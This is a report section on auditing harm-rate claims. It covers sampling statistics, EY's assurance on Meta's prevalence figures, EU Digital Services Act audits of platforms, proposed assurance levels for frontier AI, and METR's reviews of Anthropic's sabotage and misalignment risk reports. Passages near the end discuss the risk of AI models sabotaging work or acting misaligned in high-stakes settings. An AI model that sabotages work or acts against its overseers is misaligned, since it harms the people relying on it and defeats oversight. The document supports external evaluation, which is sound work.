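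With such a rule, the company could say, "In every week since release, we have tested whether the harm rate was below 1 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence for each week, and we will withdraw this statement within two days if a test fails." The first part is about the past, and the second is a promise about the company's conduct. A failed test would end the claim, and evidence that the statement stayed up more than two days afterward would show that the company had broken its promise. The 95 percent applies to each week separately, so a model that stayed exactly at the limit all year would wrongly pass in two or three weeks on average.

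Election officials who cannot confirm a result from a sample can count every ballot. No company can have people read 10 million outputs a day, so it has to withdraw a claim it cannot confirm from a sample. Under the IAASB's fraud standard, an auditor who discovers fraud must reconsider the reliability of earlier evidence and, where relevant, the effect on audits of previous years. Similarly, a company that discovers a new attack should search its old logs for it, because graders may have missed it in samples that looked clean.

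Fixing the problem changes the system, so it does not restore the old claim. According to The Decoder, the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 before its return also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Samples and failed attacks from before the withdrawal come from the system without that filter, so any claim about the new system needs new evidence.

Continued sampling cannot detect the rarest harms in time. If an attack produces weapon instructions once in 10 million outputs, a weekly sample of 63,000 has about a 0.6 percent chance of including a case. For harms that severe, one confirmed case from any source, including a user's complaint or a bounty report, should be enough to withdraw the claim.

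## Formal assurance reports on harmful content and AI risk

A company that samples its own logs and publishes a harm rate is assessing itself. In financial reporting, an outside auditor checks the company's figures, and accountants have begun to give similar opinions about harmful content online. The published example closest to an audited harm rate covers people's posts rather than an AI model's outputs.

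### EY's opinion on Meta's figures

In May 2022 the accounting firm EY gave an opinion on figures from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for the last three months of 2021. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* contains the opinion and the figures. The main figure is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that showed content that broke Meta's rules. It is like a harm rate whose sampling unit is one view, so a post viewed a million times counts a million times.

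Meta estimates it by drawing a random or stratified sample of views and having people label the content. At least two reviewers look at each item, and a third decides if they disagree. The sample leaves out some languages and some parts of the two services, although the parts it includes account for more than 90 percent of views.

| Category | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.11% to 0.12% | 0.05% to 0.06% |
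| Violence and incitement | 0.03% to 0.04% | 0.01% to 0.02% |
| Hate speech | 0.02% to 0.03% | 0.02% to 0.03% |
| Terrorist propaganda | At most 0.05% | At most 0.06% |
| Suicide and self-injury | At most 0.05% | At most 0.05% |
| Child sexual exploitation | Not published | Not published |

The hate speech figure means that 2 to 3 of every 10,000 views showed hate speech. If that range were a 95 percent confidence interval from a simple random sample, Meta would have needed about 384,000 views, though stratifying the sample could reduce the number. Meta gives only an upper bound where violations are very rare. By the rule of three, a sample of about 6,000 views with no violations would give an upper bound of 0.05 percent.

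Meta published no rate for child sexual exploitation, perhaps the most serious category. It reported acting on 19.8 million pieces of such content on Facebook, but a count of what Meta found does not measure how much users still saw.

### What EY left out

EY gave reasonable assurance that Meta's controls over preparing the figures were effective at the end of 2021 and that Meta had calculated the figures accurately in all material respects. It gave no assurance on whether reviewers had labelled the content correctly, and no opinion on the appendix in which Meta describes its sampling and double review.

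Labeling errors matter a lot at rates this low. Suppose each reviewer wrongly labels 1 percent of harmless views as hate speech, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Under Meta's rule for settling disagreements, the final label would be wrong for about 0.03 percent of harmless views. Those errors could produce the whole published rate even if Facebook had shown no hate speech. Meta's reviewers are probably much more accurate than that, since most posts look nothing like hate speech, but EY's opinion contains no evidence either way.

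An auditor could also test the labels. In a sample of 384,000 views, about 96 would be labelled as hate speech, and an expert could recheck those in an afternoon. Checking for hate speech that the labels missed would take far longer. To show with 95 percent confidence that hate speech made up no more than 0.005 percent of the views labelled harmless, the expert would have to recheck about 60,000 of them and find no hate speech. At two minutes each, that would take about a year of full-time work.

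Meta's later *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) illustrates how much labelling can affect a prevalence estimate. The reported prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, an increase of about half. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and procedures that affected how they labelled the samples, so an accountant who checked only the arithmetic could have approved both figures.

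Comparisons over several years are harder still. Violent and graphic content made up 0.03 to 0.04 percent of Facebook views in late 2021 and 0.15 to 0.16 percent in late 2025. EY noted in 2022 that Meta changes its policies and methods from time to time, and that each change affects later figures. EY also warned that different but acceptable ways of measuring can give materially different results. A reader therefore can't tell from the two rates alone whether users were seeing more violence.

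Meta announced in March 2026 that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. It did not say in the announcement whether people would still check the labels. If a model takes over part of the reviewers' work, its error rates will affect the published figures just as a grader's do, and an assurance opinion that covers only the calculation would not address them. Meta could at least have both people and the AI tools label the same sample during the changeover, so that readers could tell a change in content from a change of grader.

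### The EU's rules for auditing large platforms

Meta chose to publish an opinion on its figures, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must conduct these audits.

Much of the vocabulary comes from accounting. A "reasonable level of assurance" means the same as it does there, and the auditor has to assess inherent, control and detection risk for each obligation. In a financial audit, an error is material if it could change the decisions of people who read the accounts. The European Commission instead defines the materiality threshold as the point beyond which deviations or misstatements would reasonably affect the audit's findings, conclusions and opinions. This gives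 an auditor little help in choosing a number, because the definition refers back to the auditor's own conclusions.

The auditor must set the threshold before testing begins and may express it in words or numbers. The Commission prescribes no figure. The audit firm Forvis Mazars has asked it to set thresholds, which would make audits easier to compare. But auditors could apply a single figure for every obligation as mechanically as some apply the 5 percent rule for profit.

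The rules on sampling are more demanding. The auditor must choose a representative sample without interference from the platform. In doing so, the auditor must take into account changes to the service during the year, personalisation, and groups such as minors, and must justify the sample size and method in the audit report. In its explanatory recitals, the Commission suggests the auditor could sample each group of users that personalisation creates, or state the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable.

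The recitals also mention adversarial testing as one way to examine algorithms in live systems. The binding articles require auditors to test the platform's internal controls, but they require tests of whether the platform complies, including tests of its algorithms, only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks such tests are necessary. The Commission gives no method for combining an adversarial result with one from a representative sample, so an auditor who found a working attack would have to judge how much it mattered.

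Some of this already applies to AI models. If a platform offers a chat function built on a large language model, the Commission wants the auditor to assess the platform's controls first, then choose tests based on how robust those controls are. The audit risk model uses the same logic, in which good controls justify less testing.

But the auditor's conclusions are about whether the platform met its legal obligations, not how often harmful content appears. For example, an auditor can find that a platform has an easy form for reporting illegal content without estimating how much illegal content people see. The auditor also has to judge whether the platform's measures against risks are reasonable, proportionate and effective, but the Regulation sets no maximum rate of harmful content to judge them against.

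Each conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that publishes one report late can therefore receive the same overall opinion as one that fails to protect children.

### The thresholds and samples that auditors used

EY audited YouTube for the 278 days from August 28, 2023 to May 31, 2024. Under the materiality threshold in Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), EY would treat an obligation as breached if a control worked for less than 95 percent of the period, if the actual or projected error exceeded 5 percent, or if it found some other material problem of quality. A control could fail for nearly 14 days without falling below the 95 percent limit.

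The same figures appear in EY's contract with Google for the following year, which Google (2025) published with the audit of its app store, Google Play. The contract defines materiality much as the SEC does. An item is material, whatever its size, if it would probably change the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the information. The contract then converts this principle into the 5 and 95 percent limits. The same limits apply to obligations as different as publishing a contact point and protecting minors, but the contract also allows for other material problems, so EY can treat a smaller failure as serious.

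EY intended its report only for Google, the Commission and the Irish regulator, not for users of Google Play, and warned others not to rely on it. A company that commissioned an audit of its chatbot would also have to decide who the report was for. This matters because a regulator might tolerate a higher failure rate than a parent choosing a chatbot for a child would.

For YouTube, EY sampled a minimum of 25 items from populations of more than 250, and a minimum of five from populations of fewer than 25. For Google Play, EY generally sampled 10 percent of the population, but no fewer than five items and no more than 25. These sizes applied when EY had evidence from several controls or from other tests. When it had only one control to test, or relied on direct tests alone, it either enlarged the sample, for example to 60, or gathered other evidence.

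In its audit of the clothing retailer Zalando, Deloitte tested 16 notices. The table shows what samples of these sizes could establish on their own if they contained no failures and came from a large population.

| Items checked | Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence | Chance of a clean sample if 5% of items fail |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 44% |
| 25 | 11% | 28% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4.6% |

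Only the sample of 60 could support EY's 5 percent threshold by itself. With 25 items, EY needs the other evidence. For an overall risk of 5 percent under the audit risk model, that evidence would have to reduce the chance of an excessive failure rate to about 18 percent (0.05 / 0.28) before EY draws the sample. The smallest samples provide even weaker evidence. If nine of 24 items were faulty, a random sample of five would miss them all about 7 percent of the time.

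When EY found one failure that it considered random, it expanded a sample of 25 items to at least 40. One failure in 40 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 11.3 percent, the same as none in 25. The extra items also give the company a second chance to pass. If EY accepts a control whenever the extra items show no failures, a control that fails 5 percent of the time has about a 45 percent chance of acceptance, compared with 28 percent if any failure in the first 25 led to rejection.

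If EY considered a failure systematic, it concluded that the company had not complied and did not extend the sample. The same rule could be useful to AI testers. If anyone can reproduce a harmful output by repeating a prompt, drawing more outputs at random may show that few people use the prompt, but it can't show that the failure was a fluke.

EY also gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of either service's algorithmic systems, although it examined parts of them where an obligation required it. The same exclusion in a chatbot audit would leave out most of what readers want to know.

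EY also says that professional standards prohibit it from developing its own criteria. Google defined ambiguous terms, and EY decided whether Google's definitions were reasonable. For example, Google must let YouTube's users communicate with it rapidly, and its benchmark was that the required steps should "not hinder submitting the communication". This benchmark sets no time limit for a reply. If an AI company wrote its own definition of harmful output, that definition could affect its result far more than any choice of sample size.

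### Differences between audit firms

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 reports, including platforms' own risk assessments as well as independent audits, and found little consistency in how firms described their samples. EY explained its sample sizes, but not which attributes it had tested or how they related to particular risks. KPMG drew random samples and made them larger where the risk was higher. Deloitte combined statistical and non-statistical sampling without saying when it used each, or which mathematical models it used to set sample sizes. Holistic AI used non-statistical methods in its audit of Wikimedia.

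Sekwenz and colleagues single out Snapchat for good practice in assessing its own risks. Snapchat draws random samples daily and reports a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percent, but that margin needs more explanation. If it means 5 percentage points, 385 items are always enough, but the result is too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 0.02 percent from one of 2 percent. If it means 5 percent of the measured rate, a rate of 0.02 percent would require about 7.7 million items.

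They call for standards that leave auditors room to adapt their methods to each platform. They also propose that auditors examine samples of the content itself. At least two people would label each item using written legal definitions, and a team of experts would settle disagreements. This would bring EU audits much closer to estimating a harm rate, and it would cover the labelling that EY excluded from its opinion on Meta.

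The result would depend on when the sample is taken. A sample taken before a platform removes anything shows what reaches its filters, while one taken afterwards shows what users see. An AI company would likewise have to choose between sampling a model's raw outputs and sampling only those that pass its safety filter.

Delay can also distort a sample, because posts disappear. In research that Sekwenz and colleagues cite, about 2 percent of Twitter posts became unavailable each month over the first 18 months. At that rate, an auditor sampling a year later would miss about a fifth of the posts, probably including many that the platform had removed for breaking its rules. A chatbot company that deletes conversations after a few weeks would leave its auditor with a similar gap.

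### Audits with missing conclusions

An auditor also needs access to evidence. FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, for the year to August 23, 2024. Its report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, leaves out obligations for which FTI lacked enough evidence to give any level of assurance. FTI reported "No Conclusion" on whether X handled reports of illegal content in a timely, diligent and objective way. It adds that it could collect less evidence because X considered some information commercially or legally privileged.

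FTI also used its own definition of reasonable assurance. It said there was no other relevant definition, although the Commission's Regulation contains one. FTI's definition required less than a guarantee, but enough comfort to be "considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved". The Commission requires a high level of assurance, whereas FTI's wording could justify a much lower one if better evidence seemed too expensive. Two auditors could therefore both report "reasonable assurance" while providing quite different levels of it.

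FTI's overall opinion was negative. A different firm, BDO, audited X the next year, in 2025, and also gave a negative overall opinion, but for a different reason. BDO did not test 10 obligations, including handling reports of illegal content and assessing and reducing risks to society, because the Commission was already investigating X's compliance with them. BDO says that without this gap its overall conclusion would have been positive with comments.

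BDO left out 10 of the 75 obligations in scope, which were the ones the Commission had reason to suspect X of breaching. For another 14, BDO could assess only the design of X's procedures, because no relevant case had arisen. The other 51 received positive conclusions, some with comments, but they are a poor guide to the 10 left out, because those were not a random selection.

A positive conclusion may cover something much narrower than harm. BDO gave X a positive conclusion on its commitments under a code of conduct on illegal hate speech after checking that X had documented performance indicators and information on how it moderated hate speech. BDO gave no estimate of how much hate speech users saw. Its appendix on sampling methodology contains no sample sizes. In the appendix, BDO rates each kind of audit risk only as low, medium or high, so readers cannot multiply the risks together.

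### Assurance levels for AI developers

AI developers have no established equivalent of these audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from more than 20 organisations, proposes one for the companies that build the most capable models. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally, because testing one public model can miss risks that arise elsewhere.

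Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend AAL-1, which represents the best current practice, as a starting point for advanced AI in general, and see AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks.

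AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Financial auditors do not claim this level of certainty and accept that they will sometimes miss fraud.

The levels describe how deeply an auditor looks and how much the auditor takes on trust. They do not specify a confidence level for a harm rate. An AAL-1 auditor who drew a random sample of 3,000 outputs from a log supplied by the company would face the same sampling risk as an AAL-4 auditor who drew the same number. The AAL-4 auditor would have much better grounds for believing that the log was complete and that the company had not changed it. A reader needs to know both the level of access and the sample size, because they address different risks.

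Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of checking those the company has selected. This conflicts with the standards EY described in its audits for Google. An independent body could resolve this by defining a harmful output, so that neither the company nor its accountant has to. Brundage and colleagues do recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, with government approval of its standards.

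Another proposal, from Brundage and colleagues, is that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when an important condition no longer applies. An AI company may alter a model or its surrounding software within days of an audit, and users may change what they ask. EY only warned in its platform audits that its conclusions might not hold in future periods. Automatic expiry would still require someone to monitor the conditions, and a company might not notice at once that a new attack had changed the requests it received.

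### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Two of the most detailed published outside reviews of an AI developer's safety claims are by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Both reviews examine Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk, which can't be settled by counting outputs.

Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible, and that the argument also covered future models within a stated scope. Covering future models made this claim more ambitious than those in a financial audit, where an accountant's opinion on last year's figures does not extend to next year's.

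The next spring, METR openly criticized Anthropic's argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's reviewers, who had access to confidential material, said in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR published the original review and an updated version, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report. Financial auditors also ask companies to correct errors before publication, but readers rarely see the draft the auditor objected to.

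Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document, in August 2026. It covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

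An auditor would describe this as low inherent risk combined with high detection risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the models' limited abilities made METR 95 percent sure that the risk was low before it read Anthropic's evidence, and that Anthropic's methods would detect a high risk only 20 percent of the time. If those methods found nothing, METR's confidence would rise only to about 96 percent. If a more capable model reduced METR's initial confidence to 50 percent, the same result would raise it only to about 56 percent. METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic could therefore disappear as the models improved, even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same.

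METR's statement also differs in kind from an audit opinion. Under the EU's rules, an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance has to explain why. METR could say that the claim was probably right but that the evidence for it was inadequate, which is more informative than either a positive opinion or no conclusion. However, readers have to weigh METR's judgement themselves, because no standard threshold defines "low" risk.

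### Assurance on a model's harm rate

None of these engagements gives reasonable assurance on the rate at which a deployed AI model produces harmful outputs. EY's opinion on Meta covers how a rate was calculated, but that rate is for people's posts, and the opinion doesn't cover the labels. The platform auditors assessed legal duties, and METR reviewed an argument about catastrophic risk. An engagement that gives this assurance could exist privately. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually give outsiders access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

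OpenAI's rates for live ChatGPT traffic are closer to this report's subject, but its own researchers produced them. An accountant could check those figures as EY checked Meta's, by testing whether the sample was random, the log complete and the arithmetic correct. The accountant could then correctly confirm that the grader had flagged about 0.31 percent of GPT-5.4's sampled replies for prohibited content, even if most of those flags were mistakes.

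A stronger opinion would require the auditor to sample outputs from the log and have independent people label them. To claim with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of outputs were harmful, the auditor would need a sample of 2,995 outputs with none labeled harmful. If two reviewers each spent two minutes on every output, the labeling would take about 200 hours. More than 70 people worked on EY's audit of Google Play, so an audit of that size could easily include such a test.

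For fairly common harms, the main obstacles would be getting full access to the logs, a definition of harm that the company could not adjust to suit the result, and enough agreement between reviewers to apply it, rather than the labour of sampling. For a claimed rate of one in a million, labour would also be an obstacle, since two reviewers would need about 200,000 hours.
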